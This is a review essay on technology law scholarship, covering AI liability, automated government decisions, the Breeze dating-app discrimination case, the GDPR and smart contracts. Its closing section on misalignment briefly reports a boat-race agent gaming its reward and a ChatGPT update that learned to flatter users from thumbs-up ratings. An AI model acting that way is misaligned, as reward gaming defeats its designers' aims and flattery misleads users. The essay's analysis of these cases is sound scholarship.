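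Attendance was low too, and the chairs ended up doing much of the writing. The technical team struggled to fit its work in with that of the policy staff, some of whom questioned its right to make decisions. A policy officer told Haitsma that the directorate carried out parliament's motions but did not check whether discrimination had decreased.

Haitsma recommends involving citizens and civil society directly, inviting people to specific sessions instead of relying on a standing group, coordinating more from the top, and evaluating the results. His evidence is strongest for evaluation, because the officials said it was missing. Involving citizens would plausibly have improved the framework, but he infers this from theory and did not test it.

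### Staff as the safeguard

Australia's trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, relied on a check made while people were using the tool. The trial ran from January to June 2024 and involved more than 7,400 public servants in over 50 agencies, according to the Digital Transformation Agency (2024), which coordinated it. The agency suggested uses such as summarising meetings, writing internal correspondence and outlining presentations. Participants had to complete training and knowledge tests, the trade publication FST reported, and be able to explain and justify their advice.

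*Risk Regulation of Generative AI* (Lamchek and Trieu, 2026) uses the Copilot trial as a case study of how a government manages the risks of generative AI tools. The government relied on staff to review and fact-check Copilot's output, on tests of whether agencies were ready, and on contractual assurances from vendors.

Staff who attended a meeting can quickly check Copilot's summary of it, but those who missed it would have to listen to the recording, which is the work Copilot was supposed to save. Lamchek and Trieu want more support for users who lack the time, knowledge or experience to check properly. One danger is automation bias, the tendency to stop looking for errors once a machine has provided an answer.

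They also found that the safeguards largely left out the effects on teams and on people's abilities in the long run. A public servant who no longer writes summaries may become worse at spotting a bad one, which would weaken the check itself. Their last concern is government chatbots. They want the government to require developers, agencies and users to work together on them. When a chatbot answers the public directly, no member of staff reads the answer first.

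People who read an AI system's output cannot fix some of its faults. In its evaluation of the trial, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI* warned that poor data security and information management could give Copilot access to sensitive files. Only the people who control access to those files can fix this problem.

### Regulators with algorithms of their own

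Regulators have started using machine learning too. Lorenz, van Erp and Meijer (2022), in *Machine-learning algorithms in regulatory practice*, distinguish three situations. A regulator may regulate algorithms, for example by examining a bank's credit-scoring model. It may regulate through algorithms, for example by using a model to choose which companies to inspect. Or it may do both at once, for example by using software to test the bank's model.

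Most earlier research on the subject was legal or technical. Lorenz and his co-authors approach it from the sociology of institutions. They use the literature and examples from Dutch regulatory agencies to identify nine organisational challenges.

An inspectorate might train a model on past inspections and send its staff wherever the model predicts the highest risk. Experienced inspectors may ignore the ranking. If they follow it, the agency collects new data mainly on companies the model already rated as high-risk, so it may never find out what the model misses. Better code alone won't solve this, so organisation matters too. Someone has to set aside some visits for randomly chosen companies, and managers have to accept that inspectors will find nothing on many of them.

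The nine challenges are a starting point for research, and Lorenz and his co-authors call for empirical work to follow. The challenges also add to Söderlund's worry that national authorities lack money and specialists for the AI Act, since an agency may hire the specialists and still fail to change how its inspectors work.

### Explaining a score to a litigant

When a decision goes against someone, they first need to know why. In *Explaining and Contesting Judicial Profiling Systems*, Metikoš (2024) asks what a right to an explanation can do for people whom courts assess using software. A well-known American example of such software is COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld a sentence given with the help of COMPAS, although the company behind it kept secret how it weighed its factors.

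An explanation would give a litigant something specific to dispute, such as a wrong fact or an irrelevant factor. But Metikoš identifies three obstacles. Some systems are too opaque to explain, disclosure may raise concerns about integrity, and other people or companies may have rights in the information. It may be too late to overcome these obstacles by the time of the trial. Metikoš therefore argues that developers must make the systems "contestable by design", through technical and organisational measures before and during development. They could choose a simpler model, record the data behind each score and have the supplier agree in its contract to disclose how the system works.

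The article is a doctrinal analysis of EU data protection law, the right to a fair trial and the AI Act. Metikoš concludes that these laws contain loopholes and only partially protect the ability to contest a system. Protection under the GDPR has since improved. In February 2025, in a case about a credit score produced by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated result. If the company claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator must see the information and weigh the company's interests against the person's.

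Progress is slower under the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on many high-risk systems. Until the delayed duties for those systems start in December 2027, a court may have to explain a system whose developer had no duty under the Act to make it explainable. In later work in another journal, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) discuss the moral theories that could justify the right and help determine what it requires.

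### Breeze: discrimination without a box for ethnicity

Sometimes nobody affected by an automated decision knows there is anything to contest. Thomas Crul, a data analyst at the Dutch dating app Breeze, suspected that its matching algorithm was reinforcing human prejudice and putting users of non-Dutch background at a disadvantage, according to Global Dating Insights' *Breeze looks to fix its discriminatory AI*. The company itself took the problem to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body.

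A matching algorithm can have this effect without data on anyone's ethnicity. It typically uses past likes to predict which profiles a user will like, and shows those first. If many users pass over people with darker skin or foreign names, those people's profiles get fewer likes, and the algorithm starts to rank them lower.

The app can widen the gap in likes that its users' prejudice creates. Suppose users like 30% of the majority profiles they see and 20% of the minority profiles. If the app shows each profile 100 times, a majority user gets 30 likes and a minority user gets 20. If it instead shows profiles in proportion to their expected likes, so that the minority profile appears only 67 times, the minority user gets about 13 likes, less than half as many as the majority user.

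In September 2023 the Institute decided that Breeze was right to suspect discrimination and had to prevent it. Crul had feared that a correction might count as a "preferential policy", which Dutch equality law allows only in limited circumstances. The Institute held that measures needed to prevent indirect discrimination do not count as such a policy. Its decisions are not legally binding, but they carry weight.

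De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, combine law and computer science to ask whether the discrimination was illegal and how dating apps can reduce it. Under EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. Such a practice is lawful only if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Breeze's aim, arranging dates that people want, is legitimate. Whether its ranking is necessary depends on whether a fairer one would lead to about as many dates, which the company could test.

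The table sets out common techniques from research on fair machine learning and the legal difficulty that each would raise for a dating app.

| Technique | How it works | Legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Remove revealing data | The developer deletes names, photos and similar clues from the algorithm's input | Past likes still carry the pattern, and equality law looks at the effect, so the app may still discriminate |
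| Correct the training data | Likes received by the disadvantaged group count for more | The company must know or guess who belongs to the group, and the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity |
| Constrain the model | Training penalises the model if average scores differ between groups | The company needs the same data, and the law does not say how large a difference is acceptable |
| Re-rank the results | The group gets a minimum share of appearances | Ethnicity now directly affects who appears, so the company must show that it is removing a disadvantage and not granting a preference |
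| Add chance | Some profiles appear whatever their score | The app can do this without data on ethnicity, but the company cannot easily show that the gap has closed |

In almost every row, a company needs to know its users' ethnicity to show that it treats ethnic groups equally, but privacy law discourages it from collecting that information. The GDPR allows collection with explicit consent, but the users who agree may differ from those who refuse. An app that instead guesses ethnicity from photos will misclassify some of the people it is meant to protect.

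### Does the system work at all?

A fair and well-explained system may still be useless. In *Human rights requirements for person-based predictive policing*, Warso (2022) considers software that predicts which individuals will be involved in crime. An earlier version, *Person based predictive policing* (2022), describes her material as two groups of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, one on police databases and watchlists and the other on new police technology.

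Under the Court's three-step test, interference with private life must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be "necessary in a democratic society". Warso argues that judges cannot assess the last step without evidence that the method is accurate and effective. She found the Court unwilling to critically examine claims about a technology's usefulness, and she expects this to leave a "severe blind spot" if a predictive policing case comes before it.

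Another invented example shows why the evidence matters. Suppose 100 people in a city of 100,000 will commit a serious violent crime next year, and a tool identifies 90 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. That 5% is 4,995 people, so fewer than 2% of those on the police list would be future offenders. A judge who heard only that the tool finds 90% of offenders would not know that it also wrongly flags thousands of people.

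Judges could apply Warso's demand without running the statistics themselves. They can ask the government for its evidence and find against it if it has none. The demand is therefore compatible with the view, raised as an objection, that an international court should leave technical judgments to national authorities, which know more about local policing. A new method has no track record, but the police could first test it on old data without acting on the results.

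Since Warso wrote, the AI Act has banned predictions of individual criminality based solely on profiling or personality traits. Tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts remain legal, so her question still applies to them. NL Times reported that the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism wants the government to show that profiling is effective and does no harm. Haitsma recounts that Amsterdam put considerable effort into a responsible algorithm called Smart Check but dropped it when doubts about discrimination and effectiveness persisted.

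### Who should do the checking

The articles differ on who should hold automated decisions to account, partly because they use different methods. Doctrinal analysis can show that Parliament has no role, that a right has loopholes or that judges skip a question, but not how often government software breaks the law. Haitsma's interviews revealed the officials' reason for excluding non-profits, which is not in any statute. The Copilot case study shows which safeguards a government relied on when it was in a hurry to learn. To find out how well staff catch errors, researchers would have to plant some and count how many the staff find.

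The articles disagree most clearly about how much to rely on individuals. In 2017 Edwards and Michael Veale argued that a right to an explanation was probably the wrong remedy for algorithmic harm. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards still object to laws that leave people to protect themselves against governments and companies that know far more. Metikoš keeps the right but makes it depend on duties for developers, which narrows the disagreement. Individuals also have an advantage over any official assessor because they know their own lives. An assessment may show that a system is accurate on average, while the person concerned can see that it used someone else's conviction.

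Lamchek and Trieu want to strengthen reviews by staff, whereas Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards doubt that people can meaningfully oversee a system that makes vast numbers of decisions in minutes, unless its designers built legal requirements into it from the start. The two views fit different tools, since a public servant can read a draft letter before sending it, but nobody can reread every decision of a system that processes benefit claims in bulk.

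Courts can force disclosure, but only once someone brings a case. Breeze asked the equality body for advice before there was a case, and got an answer. Government departments could ask just as early, but low compliance with Britain's existing duty to consult suggests that few will unless someone can stop them from going ahead.

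## Articles on liability, training data and rules built into software

When an AI system harms someone, a court may have to decide who pays. The victim usually has to show that a person or company failed to take proper care, which is hard if the system learned its behaviour from data and nobody could have predicted it. *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* (Waltermann, 2021) gives an example from German contract law. If a software agent breaks a contract and its operator did nothing wrong, the other party bears the loss.

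### Holding the AI itself responsible

One way to close this gap would be to make the AI itself legally responsible. Waltermann does not recommend this, but she rejects three common reasons for ruling it out.

Some scholars think the law cannot hold an AI responsible, because it has no consciousness, free will or intentions and so is not a "real" agent. Waltermann replies that lawmakers can attach responsibility to whatever they like. Medieval courts tried animals, and modern law treats companies and a river in New Zealand as legal persons.

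Others accept that the law could do it but think it should not, for the same reason. Waltermann answers that people are not "real" agents in the required sense either. She cites a 2005 study in which participants compared a man and a woman for police chief, one streetwise and the other well educated. Participants preferred the man whichever profile he had, and believed they were choosing him because of that profile. In another experiment, researchers magnetically stimulated people's brains to make them move a finger, and the people reported that they had chosen the movement. Waltermann also cites Benjamin Libet's finding that brain activity builds up before people are aware of deciding to move.

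Waltermann concludes in her abstract that there is "no such thing as 'real' agency", but her article supports a weaker claim. She writes that none of these findings proves the ordinary view wrong, only that they make it less solid. Some of the findings are also disputed. In 2012 the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and colleagues explained Libet's build-up as largely random fluctuation. Waltermann also cites a study in which judges' parole decisions varied with the time since their last break, but critics point out that the cases did not come up in random order.

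Even undisputed findings of this kind would show only that people often misjudge why they acted. The law requires only that people be able to understand a rule and act on it, which is why it excuses small children. Today's AI models can follow a written rule too, but a fine costs them nothing because they own nothing. That is a reason to treat people and AI differently that doesn't depend on intuitions about free will. Waltermann asks her opponents for this sort of argument, and she is right that "it isn't a real agent" is not enough.

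The remaining worry is that companies would escape responsibility by shifting it to an AI. Waltermann replies that the law can hold both the company and the AI responsible, as it already does with people. If a careless driver injures a pedestrian and a careless doctor makes the injury worse, both are liable. Under the Principles of European Tort Law, a set of non-binding model rules, a victim can claim the full loss from any one of those responsible for it.

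This would stop companies from using the AI to avoid liability, but it would also remove most of the reason for making the AI responsible. Suppose a delivery robot injures a cyclist, who loses €50,000. If the operator is liable as well, the cyclist will claim from the operator, and the robot's liability adds nothing. Otherwise, the cyclist has a claim against a machine with no money. The idea has one possible use under the model rules, which make people liable for harm done by an "auxiliary", such as an employee. If a robot counted as an auxiliary, its operator would have to pay for its errors even without being at fault. But a legislature could impose that duty directly, without deciding what kind of agent a robot is.

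### Limited recognition

Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, draws on much the same history. Roman lawyers let towns and guilds act as single legal subjects, and later lawmakers did the same for companies, because it was useful and not because these bodies had moral worth. Baeyaert, an independent researcher who advises company boards, thinks full personhood for AI would be premature and proposes a limited status in high-stakes fields such as finance and medical diagnosis. In one version he discusses, an AI system could hold assets, take on contractual duties and pay compensation when no human is clearly at fault.

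The European Parliament raised a similar idea in 2017, when it suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons". Critics objected that companies could avoid blame by setting up AI shells. Baeyaert takes this objection seriously, noting that companies got legal personality for practical reasons and that American companies later used it to claim constitutional rights, including free speech. In response, he proposes that a statute narrowly define what the AI can do in law, that auditors examine it, and that people or companies keep ultimate liability. He also favours strict liability, under which developers or users of a system pay for the harm it does whether or not they were careless.

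Strict liability, however, would achieve most of what a new legal status for AI is meant to achieve. If a hospital must pay for every injury its diagnostic software causes, the patient gains nothing from making the software a legal subject. Baeyaert's own recommendations rule out delegating liability to "non-sentient agents", which is hard to reconcile with a status meant to let AI bear some liability. A separate fund could help when every human defendant is bankrupt, but compulsory insurance, as for cars, would do the same.

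Scholars outside the journal have reached similar conclusions. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, finds that neither practical convenience nor moral worth yet justifies making AI a legal person. The philosopher Christian List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers make it moral or someone agrees to take over liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, considers the demand for moral AI too onerous. He adds that liability agreements would work only by applying existing norms of group responsibility, so AI needs no special norms.

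### The liability directive that the EU dropped

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a more modest measure, the AI Liability Directive, which left the definitions of fault, damage and causation to each member state and only made it easier for victims to prove their case. Under the proposal, a court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. It could also presume that the company's fault had led to the system's harmful output if the victim proved the fault, showed that it had probably influenced the output, and proved that the output had caused the damage. The company could then try to disprove the link between its fault and the output.

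In *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* (2024), Li and Schütte examined how far the directive would help victims. The proposal covered only fault-based claims outside contract. In France, a victim who has a contract with the company generally cannot sue it in tort, while in Germany the victim can choose between contract and tort. An injured customer might therefore have got the directive's help with evidence in Germany but not in France.

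The proposal also excluded harm that resulted from a person's assessment of an AI system's advice. The Commission reasoned that if a doctor misread the output of a diagnostic tool, the injury could be traced to that mistake without explaining how the tool worked. This makes sense when a doctor overrules the tool, but it is less convincing when a doctor follows a score that nobody can explain, because the patient then faces the same problem of proof.

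Li and Schütte doubted that the AI Liability Directive would harmonise liability itself. The Commission planned to start with rules on evidence and perhaps harmonise liability later, but member states had never agreed on a common law of damages. According to Freshfields' *Directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence*, several governments voiced concerns when talks resumed after the AI Act, and suggested dropping the talks again. The Commission gave up the proposal in 2025, before even the evidence rules were adopted. Baeyaert cites the Commission's work programme for that year, while Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* (2025) dates the move to May.

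This supports Li and Schütte's view that national differences were the main obstacle, though they had expected those differences to block the later stage. Baeyaert also blames lobbying by technology companies. (He misdates the 2022 proposal to 2021.)

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers part of the gap for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and does not require victims to prove fault. Courts can order disclosure and, in difficult cases, presume a defect or a causal link. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination. Someone unfairly rejected by hiring software must still rely on other laws, such as those on equality and data protection.

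### How much personal data a system needs

Under the GDPR, a company may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose (data minimisation). It must state that purpose when it collects the data, and may not later use the data for an incompatible one (purpose limitation). Critics have called both principles unworkable for AI, which often improves with more data and puts old data to new uses. In 2021, Biega and Finck tested that view against computer science research in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*.

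They looked at systems that personalise services, profile people or make decisions about them. In a 2008 study of personalised search, each extra piece of information about a user improved the results by less than the one before. Later studies found the same pattern in translation, image recognition and recommendations. Biega's own simulations randomly shuffled search queries and product ratings between users' profiles. The system kept the same amount of data and could still personalise fairly well, although the individual profiles became less accurate.

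Biega and Finck give no general figure for how much data companies could do without, and there probably isn't one. Some research they cite describes a model's error as a power of the amount of data. Suppose error is proportional to *n*^(−0.1), where *n* is the number of examples. A system that is wrong 10% of the time would be wrong about 10.7% of the time with half the data, and 12.6% with a tenth of it. A shop recommending books could easily accept that increase, but a hospital might not. Whether the other nine tenths of the data are "necessary" depends on how much accuracy the purpose requires, and the GDPR does not set a required level of accuracy.

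This is part of the first obstacle that Biega and Finck identify, which is that nobody has turned the legal principles into something engineers can measure. Fairness is another obstacle, because a small average loss of accuracy can hide a large one for a minority, and a company that deletes sensitive data finds it harder to check for discrimination, as the Breeze case showed. Removing someone's data from a trained model is also costly, since the developer may have to retrain it. Finally, regulators rarely enforce the principles, so companies have little reason to solve the other problems.

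The evidence predates the spread of chatbots and mostly concerns systems with a narrow task. For a book recommender, one can at least ask when extra data stop helping. That question is harder to answer for a general-purpose model, because it has no single task to test and its developer can nearly always name a skill that more text would improve.

Purpose limitation fits general-purpose models even less well, because "general purpose" hardly specifies a purpose. In *Updating purpose limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) propose applying the principle to the trained model as well as to the data. A hospital could then train a model to study depression, but nobody could reuse it to screen job applicants, even if the model contained no personal data. This would close a loophole, but regulators would have to track models as they pass between companies.

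### News in language models

Newspapers contain a lot of personal data, and many publishers now license their articles to AI companies. In the 2026 volume of Technology and Regulation, Gionata Bouché and Marten Steketee examine how the GDPR applies to these deals. They compare three ways of using the articles and ask who is responsible for the data, whether the use is lawful and transparent, and whether the special rules for journalism apply.

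The table covers similar questions about an old article that accuses a named man of fraud. A court later acquitted him, and the newspaper has corrected its archive.

| Question | Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the article? | The developer trains a general model on it, along with vast amounts of other text | The developer trains an existing model further on a smaller collection, such as one paper's archive | The system searches the archive when a user asks something, and gives the model the matching passages |
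| Who is responsible under the GDPR? | Mainly the developer, though the publisher answers for handing over the archive | The publisher if it orders the model for its own use, otherwise the developer or both | Whoever runs the chatbot, and the publisher too if they plan the service together |
| What is the likely legal ground? | The developer's legitimate interests, if the man's interests do not outweigh them | The same test, which is easier to apply to a narrow purpose | The same test, with a closer link to the original purpose of informing readers |
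| How would the man find out? | Probably only from a general notice, since the developer can hardly contact everyone in the news | From a notice about a specific project | From the chatbot's answer, if it names its source |
| How does the correction take effect? | The developer retrains the model or filters its answers | The developer repeats a smaller training run, but the original model may still repeat the claim | The publisher updates the archive that the system searches |

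Retrieval looks best for the man in the article. But a retrieval system still needs a pre-trained language model, which may have been trained on the same article, so the old accusation could resurface. Retrieval may also involve the publisher more closely in running the service, and so give the publisher more responsibility.

The rules on journalism could ease these duties. Article 85(2) of the GDPR requires member states to make exemptions where they are necessary for journalism, so the details vary by country. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice defined journalism broadly, as disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public. A chatbot that answers questions about the day's news might qualify. The exemption seems much less likely to cover training a general model that also writes poems and computer code. An exemption that covers a publisher's reporting may well not cover the licensing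 deal, and Bouché and Steketee advise publishers to examine their position carefully.

### Writing rules into software

A company could also build such duties into its systems, which is the idea behind regulation by design. This is difficult because legal rules are often vague and programs need exact instructions. For example, the GDPR lets a company keep personal data for no longer than necessary, but a program that deletes old records needs a specific number of days.

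In Technology and Regulation (2021), Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux, Simon Mayer and Zaïra Zihlmann recommend "softcoding", which means keeping choices such as time limits separate from the program so that users can inspect and change them. In a hard-coded system, a programmer might write a limit of 180 days into the program itself, where users cannot see or change it. If a court later decides that 180 days is too long, a company with a softcoded system can change the setting without rewriting the software.

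Softcoding makes a legal interpretation visible, which is useful even if the interpretation is wrong. But the company still decides which settings to offer and sets the defaults, which most people never change. Softcoding also suits explicit rules better than machine learning. A developer can offer a setting for how long a system keeps data, but a neural network has no such setting for what it treats as a good job applicant.

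Scholars also disagree about what regulation by design is. In Technology and Regulation (2024), Kostina Prifti distinguishes two common views. "Essentialists" see it as the result of policies made by public bodies. "Functionalists" think anyone can regulate, but treat design as merely a tool for doing so. Suppose a bank's app holds every payment to a new recipient for 24 hours to prevent fraud. Essentialists would call this regulation only if it resulted from a public policy, while functionalists would say that the bank is regulating and its designers are just carrying out the plan.

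Prifti's "pragmatist" alternative treats regulation as the activity of making rules, which people can do through many social practices, including design. On this view, the app's designers themselves make a rule when they choose 24 hours, using the standards of their own trade, such as ease of use. This gives critics a reason to examine design decisions that no legislator or manager discussed. The concept risks becoming too broad, because almost every feature of an app steers its users somehow. Prifti's account therefore needs a way to tell a rule from a side effect.

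Smart contracts take the opposite approach to softcoding. They are programs, usually stored on a blockchain, that carry out an agreement automatically, and supporters value them because nobody can change them afterwards. Eliza Mik, one of the journal's editors, argued in Technology and Regulation (2022) that they neither remove the need for trust nor guarantee that the parties get what they agreed. The code may misstate the agreement, and nobody can write perfect code; making it public and unchangeable does not help with either problem.

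A smart contract might pay a farmer €10,000 if less than 20 millimetres of rain falls in June. The farmer must trust the weather station that supplies the figure, the programmer who wrote the rule and the insurer who is supposed to fund the account, since the code cannot pay out of an empty one. Bugs are also a danger. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts, and drained about a third of its money. Most users of the Ethereum blockchain then agreed to reverse the theft, so the investors still depended on other people to get their money back.

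Smart contracts do reduce the risk that an insurer will withhold payment out of spite or to gain time, because it cannot do so once it has locked the money in. Mik's argument allows for that, since she denies only that smart contracts remove the need for trust. If a contract includes a way to correct errors, the parties must again trust whoever controls it, but the EU evidently thought this worthwhile. The Data Act, as adopted in 2023, required smart contracts for data sharing to include a means of stopping them.

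### Users and misalignment

In the 2025 volume of Technology and Regulation, Morraya Benhammou looks at AI misalignment from the user's side, distinguishing user responsibility, user intent and user influence. She uses the term more broadly than AI researchers, who usually call a system misaligned if it pursues aims that its designers did not intend. For example, a program trained to score points in a boat race may learn to circle around collecting bonuses instead of finishing.

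Benhammou's examples include people who unwittingly spread a chatbot's invented facts and people who deliberately use AI for propaganda. Both can damage public knowledge, which is her main concern, but they call for different remedies. Using AI for propaganda is misuse by the usual definition, because the system does what its user wants, and a model that follows instructions perfectly would suit a propagandist well. Unwittingly spreading invented facts is mainly a problem of unreliable output and careless readers, and better training might help by making a model invent less.

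User influence comes closer to the usual meaning. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If people prefer flattery, a model may learn to flatter even though its designers wanted honest answers. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model excessively agreeable. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

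Benhammou also discusses model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose accuracy and variety. Users contribute to it by filling the web with AI-generated text. Developers can partly protect their models by keeping older, human-written text in the training data.

Benhammou supports her argument with a survey of what people know about generative AI and their own role in it. A survey like this can show whether users realise that chatbots make things up, but showing that users' behaviour changes the models would require comparing models trained with and without their feedback. She concludes that users can control only their "acceptance through ignorance", meaning whether they believe the output without knowing its limits. That seems too narrow, since in her own examples users also decide what to publish and which answers to reward.
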